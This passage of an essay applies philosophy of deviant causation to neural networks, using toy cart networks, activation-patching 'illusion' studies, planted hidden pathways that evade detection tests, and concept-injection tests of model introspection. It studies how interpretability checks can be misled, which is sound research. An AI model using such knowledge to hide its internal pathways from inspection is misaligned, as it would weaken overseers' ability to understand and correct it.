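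This is good advice about naming features. Before we say that a feature is a model's belief that the train is out of service, we should check that it affects answers about travel plans and alibis, and that it weakens when the model reads that the train is running again. But behaviour alone may not show which of two beliefs Clouseau used. He might accuse the butler in the same words whether he was thinking of the train or the hotel, and if we corrected one belief, the other might lead him to the same conclusion. His behaviour in other situations can show that he has both beliefs, but we may have to look at what happened inside him to find out which one he used this time.

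## The hazard signal that swamps a network: can an internal pathway be deviant?

Even if we know which feature caused an output, it may not have done so because of what it stands for. Just as the climber's wish opened his hand by upsetting him, a feature can change a network's output just by being strong. The following example is artificial and uses untrained networks, but they include a step that nearly all language models also use.

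### Two networks for a cart

Suppose a delivery cart's network has to choose between "go" and "stop". It has three activations. The activation *d* is large when there is a hazard ahead, *e* when the road looks clear overall, and *u* when the sky is bright, which is irrelevant. One obstacle hardly changes how clear the road looks overall, so *e* stays at 1 throughout. Before its last step, the network divides each activation by their combined length:

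*L = √(d² + e² + u²)*

The last step produces a score for "go" over "stop", and the cart goes if the score is above zero. Two versions of the network differ only in this step:

*Network 1: score = 4e/L − 1*

*Network 2: score = 1 − 4d/L*

When there is no hazard and the sky is dull, *L* is 1. Network 1 scores 3 and Network 2 scores 1, so both carts go. When a hazard raises *d* to 10, *L* rises to about 10.05. Network 1 scores about −0.6 and Network 2 about −3, so both carts stop.

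In Network 2, the hazard signal counts against going. Network 1 has no term for *d* in its last step. The hazard signal matters there only because it increases *L*. Dividing by a larger *L* shrinks the clear-road signal until it no longer outweighs the fixed −1, and the cart stops.

Network 1 roughly resembles the climber. Its hazard signal stands for something that would be a good reason to stop and makes the cart stop, but any equally strong signal would have done the same. The comparison is imperfect because a climber's hand can open without his opening it, whereas "stop" is the same kind of output in both networks. In this respect, Network 1 is more like someone who reaches a belief by the wrong route.

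### Swapping one signal for another

The table shows what happens to the scores as the activations change, with *e* always at 1.

| Activations | *L* | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0, *u* = 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 (go) | 1.00 (go) |
| *d* = 1, *u* = 0 | 1.41 | 1.83 (go) | −1.83 (stop) |
| *d* = 2, *u* = 0 | 2.24 | 0.79 (go) | −2.58 (stop) |
| *d* = 4, *u* = 0 | 4.12 | −0.03 (stop) | −2.88 (stop) |
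| *d* = 10, *u* = 0 | 10.05 | −0.60 (stop) | −2.98 (stop) |
| *d* = 0, *u* = 10 | 10.05 | −0.60 (stop) | 1.00 (go) |
| *d* = −10, *u* = 0 | 10.05 | −0.60 (stop) | 4.98 (go) |

Both scores fall smoothly as *d* rises. This graded response shows only that the strength of the hazard signal matters. To conclude that Network 1 was weighing the hazard, an experimenter would also need evidence that what the signal stands for matters.

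We can test this with an equal-size swap. If we set *d* to 0 and *u* to 10, *L* stays the same, but the large signal is now about the sky. Network 1 still stops, with the same score, while Network 2 goes. Reversing the sign of *d* also leaves *L* unchanged, so if a negative value means there is definitely no hazard, Network 1 stops in that case too.

Ordinary driving might never reveal the difference. The two carts behave differently when *d* is between about 0.26 and 3.87, but suppose that every hazard raises *d* to 10 and that nothing else is ever nearly as large. Both carts then go on clear roads and stop at hazards. Their scores still differ, which would show if each cart chose its action at random, with the probabilities its scores imply, as language models usually do. At a hazard, Network 1 would go about 35% of the time and Network 2 about 5%. But if we change Network 1's formula to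 4.42*e*/*L* − 3.42, its scores match Network 2's both on clear roads and at hazards, and it still stops for a bright sky.

Network 2 can still be swamped. If *d* is 10 and *u* is 100, its score is about 0.6, so the cart drives towards the hazard because the sky is so bright. Its stops depend on the hazard, but it would sometimes go whether or not a hazard was present. We should therefore ask which pathway produced a particular output, rather than whether the whole network is deviant.

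### Swamping in language models

The division by *L* is realistic. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all large language models repeatedly divide their activations by a measure of the activations' overall size. In one common version, this measure is *L* divided by the square root of the number of activations. Each part of the network therefore affects almost every later part through the divisor, even if no later part uses its signal directly.

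Some parts of real networks work mainly this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", single activations in the last layer that have large outgoing weights but hardly affect the word scores directly. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated this with the divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

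The same test separates the two carts. Starting from *d* = 10, we remove the hazard signal but keep *L* at 10.05. Network 1's score stays at −0.6, although it would rise to 3 if *L* could change. Network 2's score rises from about −3 to 1 whether or not *L* can change.

Entropy neurons mostly change how confident a model is, and rarely which word it ranks highest. Dividing every score by the same number brings the scores closer together but keeps them in the same order. Network 1 can change its decision only because the −1 in its formula is not divided by *L*.

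Baroni and colleagues replaced the changing divisor with a constant at every point in the network, one at a time, with further training in between. The resulting GPT-2 models performed only slightly worse, and their confidence neurons no longer had any effect. A common way of estimating a component's direct effect treats the divisor as constant. In the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate was wrong by about half the size of the true effect on average, so an analyst who relied on it could easily overlook swamping.

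Researchers also use equal-size swaps on real models. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) added a direction for Chinese to the activations of a Qwen model with about two billion parameters. This raised the share of Chinese characters in its output to 99.4%, while a random direction of the same size produced 2.7%. When the model was writing Chinese, pushing it towards English reduced the share to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without any push.

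Two changes of equal size may disrupt a network to different degrees, so a fair comparison should match more than size. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested directions for seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models. Raj compared them with random directions of equal size, directions built from examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs equally. The real directions had substantially larger effects than any of these alternatives.

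*A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* used a similar control when testing whether models could report where in a text researchers had inserted a concept. Random directions of the same size led to correct reports in 0.84% of trials for a Qwen model, 6.71% for a LLaMA model and none for a Gemma model, far below the rates for real concepts.

These results make swamping an unlikely explanation of the effects. Consistent with this, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition (2026)* found that the concepts it studied depend mainly on the direction of a model's activations and not their length, although length affects how stable the model's writing is. But researchers made the changes in all of these experiments, and such changes need not follow the pathways that ordinary inputs use. Nobody can be sure in advance that a substitute direction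 in a real network is as irrelevant as the brightness of the sky.

### The four criteria applied to the carts

Requiring a direct cause does not reliably separate the networks. In Network 1, the hazard signal *d* affects the score only through *L*, but *L* is an intermediate step only because we calculated it separately. If we wrote the score as a single calculation, 4*e*/√(*d*² + *e*² + *u*²) − 1, nothing would come between *d* and the score. A network could also copy *d* through twenty layers before using it as Network 2 does, and its stops would depend on the hazard just as much.

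Sensitivity does better if we consider the right kind of variation. Network 1 has the kind of function Peacocke requires, which links the strength of the hazard signal to the score, but the function would be the same for a signal about anything else. By McDonnell's standard of proportionality, Sophie the pigeon pecked at the scarlet triangle because it was red, and Network 1's cart stops because *L* is above 4. The fact that the large signal was about a hazard is too specific to be the cause.

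On a dispositional account, both stops manifest stable dispositions. Network 1 is disposed to stop whenever any signal other than *e* is very large, and Network 2 is disposed to stop when the hazard signal is large relative to the rest. Turri's account would have to exclude Network 1's disposition, which is as hard as excluding the permanent malfunction that makes Wilt predict football results from lettuce. A defender could require a competence at responding to hazards, and point out that Network 1 lacks one because it also stops for bright skies. This is a good answer, but it relies on the swap to determine which disposition counts.

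Sehon would probably say that neither cart has goals, since a causal explanation of its behaviour leaves nothing out. If we apply his rules anyway, the goal of avoiding collisions makes sense of how both carts ordinarily behave. The swap is evidence against attributing this goal to Network 1, because stopping for a bright sky doesn't avoid a collision. But Sehon also asks what the agent would have done if the goal had required something else. Suppose *d* also rises when a lorry is about to hit the cart from behind, so the cart must move to avoid a collision. Network 2 would still stop. The goal-based criterion therefore counts against attributing the goal to either network, though more heavily in the case of Network 1.

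### Whether a network can have reasons

The cart seems to have no reasons that could cause anything deviantly. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing the environment, having goals, planning and learning from unexpected results. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency, because it only produces a fixed response to a stimulus. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has more. The cart has nearly as little agency as the light switch, so Network 1 has the structure of a deviant chain but is not a case of one.

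Language models are better candidates for having reasons, but Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide them. His main concern is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires thoughts that mean something to the agent and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. He thinks a language model's outputs have meaning only because people interpret them, just as a thermometer's reading is about temperature only because people interpret it that way. He adds that picking each word at random from calculated probabilities varies a model's output but doesn't amount to choosing.

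Keshet considers the reply that free action requires only the right kind of causes, ones that respond to reasons. He answers that statistical correlations govern what models do, and that models do not evaluate reasons or recognize them as reasons.

Keshet is right that picking at random is not choosing. But the random step comes last, after the network has computed the probabilities, and how it computed them is what matters here. Saying that the probabilities come from statistical correlations describes what the network learned from and leaves open what it now computes. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model trained to predict words only predicts words. They add that later training shapes models for other purposes, for example by favouring the responses that people rank highest. None of this shows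 that models respond to reasons, but we cannot conclude from their training objective alone that they don't.

*Against Coercion (2026)* suggests that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent. It uses a weak standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires a mechanism that, in at least some other situation, would recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Whether the carts meet this standard depends on what "recognize" means. If there were no hazard, there would be sufficient reason to go, and Network 1 would go. If that counts as recognition, almost any useful device responds to reasons. If recognition takes more than that, we have to ask how the reason affects the output, which is the question about deviance again.

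In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung sets a higher standard. An agent needs belief-like states that can combine with different goals and change in response to evidence. These states must also be reasons for the agent itself. Dung proposes that this condition is met if the agent can reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether this ability is necessary.

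Dung contrasts this with the philosopher Patrick Butlin's weaker view that some artificial systems act for reasons because they represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable that would be. Dung worries that a standard like this would also count calculations in the human brain that the person can neither reflect on nor experience. Network 2 meets neither standard because its hazard signal affects one score and cannot combine with anything else.

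In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They point out that coding agents divide a task into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set the agents' goals, and small changes in wording can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals. That would explain why a model's behaviour varies between conversations, but not why it varies within one.

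Part of their case for representation is that changing an internal state changes the output as expected. Network 1 passes a simple version of this test, since the cart goes if we reduce *d* from 10 to 0. Their main example is more convincing. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Swamping can easily give the right output by luck when a cart has only two outputs, but it is unlikely to pick out the legal moves for a particular Othello position.

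Written reasoning may provide a more realistic case of a reason that causes its effect in the wrong way. Many language models write out steps before answering, which helps them solve harder problems. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of these steps can have surprisingly little bearing on whether the answer is correct, and that models can even perform better after training on nonsensical steps. Suppose that replacing a model's sound reasoning with nonsense of the same length left its answer unchanged. The sound reasoning would have supported the answer and perhaps helped to produce it, but its content would have made no difference to the answer.

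Even if Keshet is right about reasons, it still makes sense to ask about pathways. An engineer who says that a model refused a request because it detected something dangerous is making a claim about what a feature did. That claim could be false in the same way that "Network 1 weighs the hazard" is false.

### What a network's pathway deviates from

Network 1 does exactly what its formula specifies, so Keil's question about what deviant chains deviate from applies to it too. At least three answers are possible: what the designer wanted, what training selected for, and how the network is now disposed to behave.

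The designer's aim is a natural standard for a machine. If an engineer meant the cart to weigh hazards, Network 1 does not work as intended. But another engineer might have noticed that only hazards produce large signals and deliberately used *L* as a simple way to detect them. The swamping would then be part of her design. Many designers specify only what a network should achieve and leave training to find the pathway. If the aim is only that the cart stop at hazards, it does not distinguish the two networks, just as the plan to press a switch and get light did not rule out the case where the husband turned on the lamp.

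Training history can supply a standard that no designer had in mind. Millière and Buckner explain why theories of representation often appeal to selection. If both flies and bees trigger a state in a frog's brain, we need some reason to say that the state represents flies and misrepresents bees. One answer is that evolution selected the state for its role in catching flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to evolution to distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing a goal.

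By this standard, whether Network 1's pathway is deviant depends on how the network was trained. If hazards never appeared in training, they stop the cart by luck. If they did appear, training may have kept the swamping because it stopped the cart at the right times. Training adjusts weights according to how they affect errors, including through *L*, so it can reinforce swamping as readily as any other useful pathway. However odd the pathway, it would then count as only slightly deviant on inputs like those used in training.

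An account based on present dispositions avoids this dependence on the past. Two identical networks respond identically to every swap, even if one was trained and the other was assembled by chance. But we cannot identify the normal pathway from dispositions alone. Network 1 reliably stops when it receives a large signal, and that disposition does not by itself make stopping a fault.

Training does keep some forms of swamping because they are useful. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a few activations that are far larger than the rest on nearly every input. Later steps give these activations very little weight, about 0.006 in one example where the average is 1. They matter mainly because they increase the divisor and so shrink everything else. When the researchers capped activations at 100 in their basic model, training failed. With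 a cap of 1,000, it finished with slightly more error. They conclude that the large activations are useful rather than a defect. However, these activations stay large whatever the input, so they could not serve as a cart's hazard signal.

Entropy neurons are closer to Network 1 because their activity depends on the input. Stolfo and colleagues found that some of them reduce a model's confidence when it is continuing a repeated passage, which makes it less confidently wrong if the repetition breaks off. If training kept them because of this effect, it would be odd to call their pathway deviant just because it runs through the divisor.

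The same reasoning applies if training kept the swamping in Network 1 because it worked. The length *L* is then a crude hazard signal, and when a bright sky stops the cart, the stop is a false alarm, like the frog's response to a bee. The pathway from hazards to stopping is no longer an accident, but it is still a mistake to say that the cart stopped because the network weighed *d* as a sign of a hazard. Anyone who believes this will wrongly expect the cart to go under a bright sky. A response can also be kept because it is useful without being done for a reason. People blink when something flies towards their eyes, and evolution presumably kept the reflex because it protects them, but they do not blink for that reason.

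## The patched activation: when a test creates its own causal route

The equal-size swap showed that Network 1 stops its cart for any large signal rather than for hazards specifically. Tests like this assume that an altered activation affects the output by the same route as an ordinary one. That was easy to check for the carts, because a one-line formula describes each of them. In a real network, changing an activation may open a route that the network never uses on its own.

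### How activation patching works

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which part of the network supplies the city, a researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activations of one part. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites that part's activations with the saved ones, and lets the later layers run. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris", the part seems to carry information about where the landmark is.

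Researchers usually report a partial effect as a fraction. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides the change the patch made by the difference between the two ordinary runs. If the score for "Paris" over "Rome" is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run and −4 in the Colosseum run, and the patch raises the Colosseum score to 2, the result is 6/8, or 75%.

Patching can show that an activation affects an answer, which a correlation between them cannot. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims". The patch certainly caused the new answer, since nothing else about the run changed. That alone doesn't show that the network ordinarily uses those activations to produce its answers. In the earlier example, the click of a dead light switch wakes a husband, who then turns on the lamp. An electrician who pressed the switch and saw the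 light come on would be right that pressing it caused the light, but wrong to conclude that the switch was wired to the lamp.

Because features are usually directions and not whole parts of a network, researchers often patch along a single direction and leave everything else alone. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p* is the strength of the activations along it, the rule is:

*patched activations = original activations + (p in the other run − p in this run) × v*

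Researchers can find the direction without guessing by using distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that keeps adjusting a direction until patching along it produces the outputs the researcher wants.

### A perfect result from a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to show how such a search can mislead. The network takes a number *x*, sets its three hidden units *h₁*, *h₂* and *h₃* to *x*, 0 and *x*, and outputs 2*h₂* + *h₃*, which always equals *x*. The first unit carries *x* but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

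Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activity from an input of 3, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The strength along this direction is 3/√2 for the input of 3 and 1/√2 for the input of 1, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to the units. They become (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

| What is patched from 3 into 1 | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
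| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, each in full | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last two patches give the same output, but in the last one the third unit still holds 1. A direction changes an output in the right way only if it both varies with the input and affects the output. Here the first unit varies with the input, and the second affects the output. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, although no input ever switches the second unit on.

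This works for any pair of numbers, so the output is perfectly sensitive to the patched value and fully meets Peacocke's standard. An equal-size control would not raise suspicion either, because the effect depends on the direction of the change (reversing it gives −1). But the sensitivity belongs to the network together with the patch. In this respect the experimenter resembles Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who supplies part of the route from an intention to a movement. However, the patient's arm really does move that way, whereas the silent route plays no part in what the network does when left alone.

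### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for silent routes in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They tested it on sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to", which should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how the model does this. Some components detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and add this information to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read and add to. Later components use the information to copy the other name.

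A block of 3,072 activations in layer 8 lies between these two groups of components and contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in this block and another in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

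| Where | Everything patched | Only the direction found | That direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of this effect. Such parts are easy to find because the block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions don't affect its output. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name-copying components do not read changed little.

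The search found an effective direction even when the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones. Its success therefore depends more on where the block lies than on what the block has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect a search to find an effective direction in any such block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

They found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, where patching a direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The effect vanished without the disconnected part. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing facts in a model's weights. This could explain why these edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. The fact may be spread over several layers, as Budding suggested, but an edit could also open a new route in a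 layer that stores nothing about it.

### Whether it is an illusion

Geiger also co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which rejects the word "illusion" and criticizes the test of removing the disconnected part. The reply applies the test to the toy network's third unit, which was supposed to be the right answer. Since the output is 2*h₂* + *h₃*, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 changes nothing. So the third unit's own direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along what is left gives an output of only 1.8, so the test rejects the unit that actually determines the output.

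That figure depends on using the leftover direction at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, as the patching rule requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same line, so the silent route passes too. In a network with a single output, the test cannot distinguish the third unit from the silent route, whether or not we rescale. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs and different directions leave different remainders.

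Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search found anything in GPT-2's block. The patch there changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They point out that a patch can remove half of a model's preference just by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference on the logarithmic scale reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size matters because several components usually share a task.

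The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers searched for each direction using a single pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than make the model give the other answer. The conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), who now include Geiger, adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

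### Matching a network to a simpler model

This dispute is partly about what an explanation of a network should look like. Geiger and colleagues have developed an answer, causal abstraction, which compares the network with a much simpler causal model of the same task. For the sentences about names, the simple model might first determine whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the name in the other position.

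We compare the simple model with the network by making the same swap in both. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name, John, came second, so the simple model outputs the first name, Mary. If we replace "second" with "first", the value from another sentence, it outputs John. In the network, we replace the activations that supposedly store name order with those from the same other sentence. If the network also outputs John, the two agree on that swap, even though John is the wrong answer for the original sentence. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps on which they agree. Wu and colleagues consider a simple model a faithful description at 100%, but only for the set of swaps tested. They report about 85% for one analysis of Alpaca, a language model, on a simple reasoning task.

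This improves on an isolated patch because the researcher must state in advance what every swap should do, including swaps that should produce errors. It also tests intermediate steps, not just the final answer. However, it doesn't exclude silent routes. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 scores 100% as the place where *x* is stored.

Wu and colleagues accept this but draw a different conclusion. We can describe the toy network's first two units by their sum and difference, *a* = (*h₁* + *h₂*)/√2 and *b* = (*h₂* − *h₁*)/√2. The output is then √2*a* + √2*b* + *h₃*, which equals *x* − *x* + *x*. On this description, *a* carries *x* to the output, *b* cancels it, and the third unit carries it again. Patching *a* alone upsets the cancellation. We have only renamed the network's parts, so it is hard to see what would make one description right and the other an illusion. Makelov and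 colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in the toy network.

They defend it for GPT-2 by arguing that if the layer 8 block really contained two signals about name order that cancel out, then so would nearly every such block between communicating components, including one filled with random numbers, which seems very unlikely. They also point out that different components of language models have been found to do different jobs, which is a reason not to mix their activations into arbitrary new units. This second argument is weaker because it supports using familiar units without showing that they are the only correct ones.

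More than one simple model can fit the same network. According to Wu and colleagues, this is likely when the network is complicated and the simple model has few steps. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite a more extreme result by Sutter and colleagues. If the translation between network and model is flexible enough, and not limited to a choice of directions, then under certain assumptions any causal model can be made to fit. A good fit may then be due more to the translation than to the network.

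### Activations the network never produces

Grant and colleagues asked how often interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two activations, and every natural input produces a point on or inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first activation from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. With enough swaps, the same will happen for any natural range that is not a box with sides parallel to the activation axes.

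Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other. This does not make the results wrong, since some changes, such as one in a disconnected direction, are harmless to a claim about the output. They call a change pernicious if it produces its effect through a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs.

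In their example, four activations feed three units, and the network answers "A" if any unit is active. The third unit is active only when *h₁* + *h₂* is greater than *h₃* + *h₄*. This never happens naturally:

| Input | Activations | Active unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | First | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Second | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | None | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | None | B |
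| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | Third | A |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | First | A |

The patch adds the average difference between the A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It turns both B answers into A, the first through the hidden unit and the second through a unit that real A inputs use. The same patch can therefore work by a deviant route on one input and an ordinary route on another, and a 100% success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Grant and colleagues add that a hidden pathway with no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tries may still change the answer in others.

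Their remedy is to add a penalty to the search that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce, and penalize distance from that average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, a version trained with only this penalty cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on types of input left out of the search.

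Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the second version has been tried only in very simple settings and that the penalty discourages harmless and harmful departures alike. Staying closer to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and they had no general way to tell which departures were harmful.

### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways of telling them apart by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then disable the pathways to see which successful patches had depended on them.

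A patched activation's distance from natural activations at the same place was an unreliable warning sign in Liu and Chen's tests. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patches partly on this basis. Liu and Chen scored such measures by how often they ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On sentences that called for "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes through planted pathways were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a pathway, while genuine changes of answer needed a larger one. The kind of distance *reward-lens* uses scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model.

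Checking neurons later in the network worked better. After each patch, Liu and Chen forced every later neuron they monitored back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or more whenever a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural. A refined version helped in some of these cases, but on one task in the largest Qwen model, no method did reliably better than guessing.

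Distributed alignment search was especially prone to finding the planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" sentences, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the more visible kind of planted pathway. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity later in the network cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the real signal, almost all of its remaining successes on these sentences came from planted pathways, even with the penalty.

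Planted pathways show that a patch can create its own causal route, but they do not show how often this happens. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search in Qwen that Liu and Chen had barred from using the main directions, where about 30% of successes on one grammar task looked suspicious. These figures are only partly reassuring because the same check caught at most 2.6% of successes through planted pathways that kept each neuron within its range. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought silent routes less likely. Liu and Chen's results therefore do not show how common such routes are inside blocks like the one in layer 8.

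### What a sound test includes

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on her claim. A silent route is not a problem if she only wants a direction that controls the output, as (1, 1, 0)/√2 does perfectly in the toy network. But to claim that the network gave a certain answer because of a certain feature, she needs evidence about what happens when nobody intervenes.

Adding a feature and removing it are both useful tests, but they are not sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, recommends looking for a pattern in which patching restores a behaviour, removal destroys it, and both results carry over to new examples. The silent direction in the toy network shows this pattern. If we remove it when the input is 1, the units become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0, as though the network had needed it. But setting the first two units to zero leaves the output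 at 1. A researcher should therefore also patch or remove the whole component that contains a direction, and explain any disagreement like the one between −8% and 46.7%. The result for the whole component can also mislead, because a backup elsewhere may hide a real contribution.

The researcher also has to trace the patch's effect through the network. If we hold the toy network's second unit at 0, the only value it takes naturally, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, so the patch no longer appears to succeed. Patching the third unit would still succeed. In a large network, she has to check that the effect passes through the components she has named, and that those components behave as they do on ordinary inputs.

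Control patches are good evidence against general disruption, but weaker evidence against a silent route, which can respond to exactly the change the researcher makes. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and compares each patch with a "placebo" that alters the same number of randomly chosen positions elsewhere in the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two neighbouring positions and finds that patches disturb both about equally, but only patches at one of them strongly affect the model's stated confidence.

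The test should include swaps for which rival simple models predict different outputs. Suppose a patch from the Colosseum sentence makes a language model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researcher can apply the same patch and ask which country the tower is in. The answer should be "Italy" if the patched direction stores a location, and "Rome" if it only makes the language model output that word. If no feasible swap distinguishes two simple models, she can claim only what they have in common.

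## The injected concept: self-reports that bypass the state they describe

Researchers also alter activations to test whether language models can introspect, or roughly, report on their own internal states. A patch can create its own causal route to an output, and in these tests it may also make the output true. If someone alters a model's activations and the model then says that something has altered them, the model is right, but it may be right only by accident, just as the nervous climber got what he wanted by accident.

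Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. This definition resembles the simple causal theory of action and has the same weakness. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* comments that deviant causal processes that shouldn't count are "easy to dream up".

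### Lindsey's experiment

The best-known test is by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he first found a direction in a model's activations for each of 50 words. For "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added a word's direction to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer. In a similar trial, a direction for text in capital letters led Claude Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought about loudness or shouting.

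Lindsey tested nine Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was then the newest. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to notice a thought before naming it and then named it correctly. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When he injected nothing, the released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Random directions were much less effective. Even at four times the usual strength, Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 out of 100.

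Two of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection are that the report must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. When a model calls itself a transformer-based language model, the description is accurate, but it isn't grounded if the model is just repeating a phrase from training.

The state must also influence the report internally, not through words the model has already written. A model under a strong injection might write a few sentences, notice that they all mention bread, and conclude that something is wrong. Anyone reading the same text could conclude this too. Comsa and Shanahan's definition doesn't require the influence to be internal. In one of their examples, a model reasons in writing about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words.

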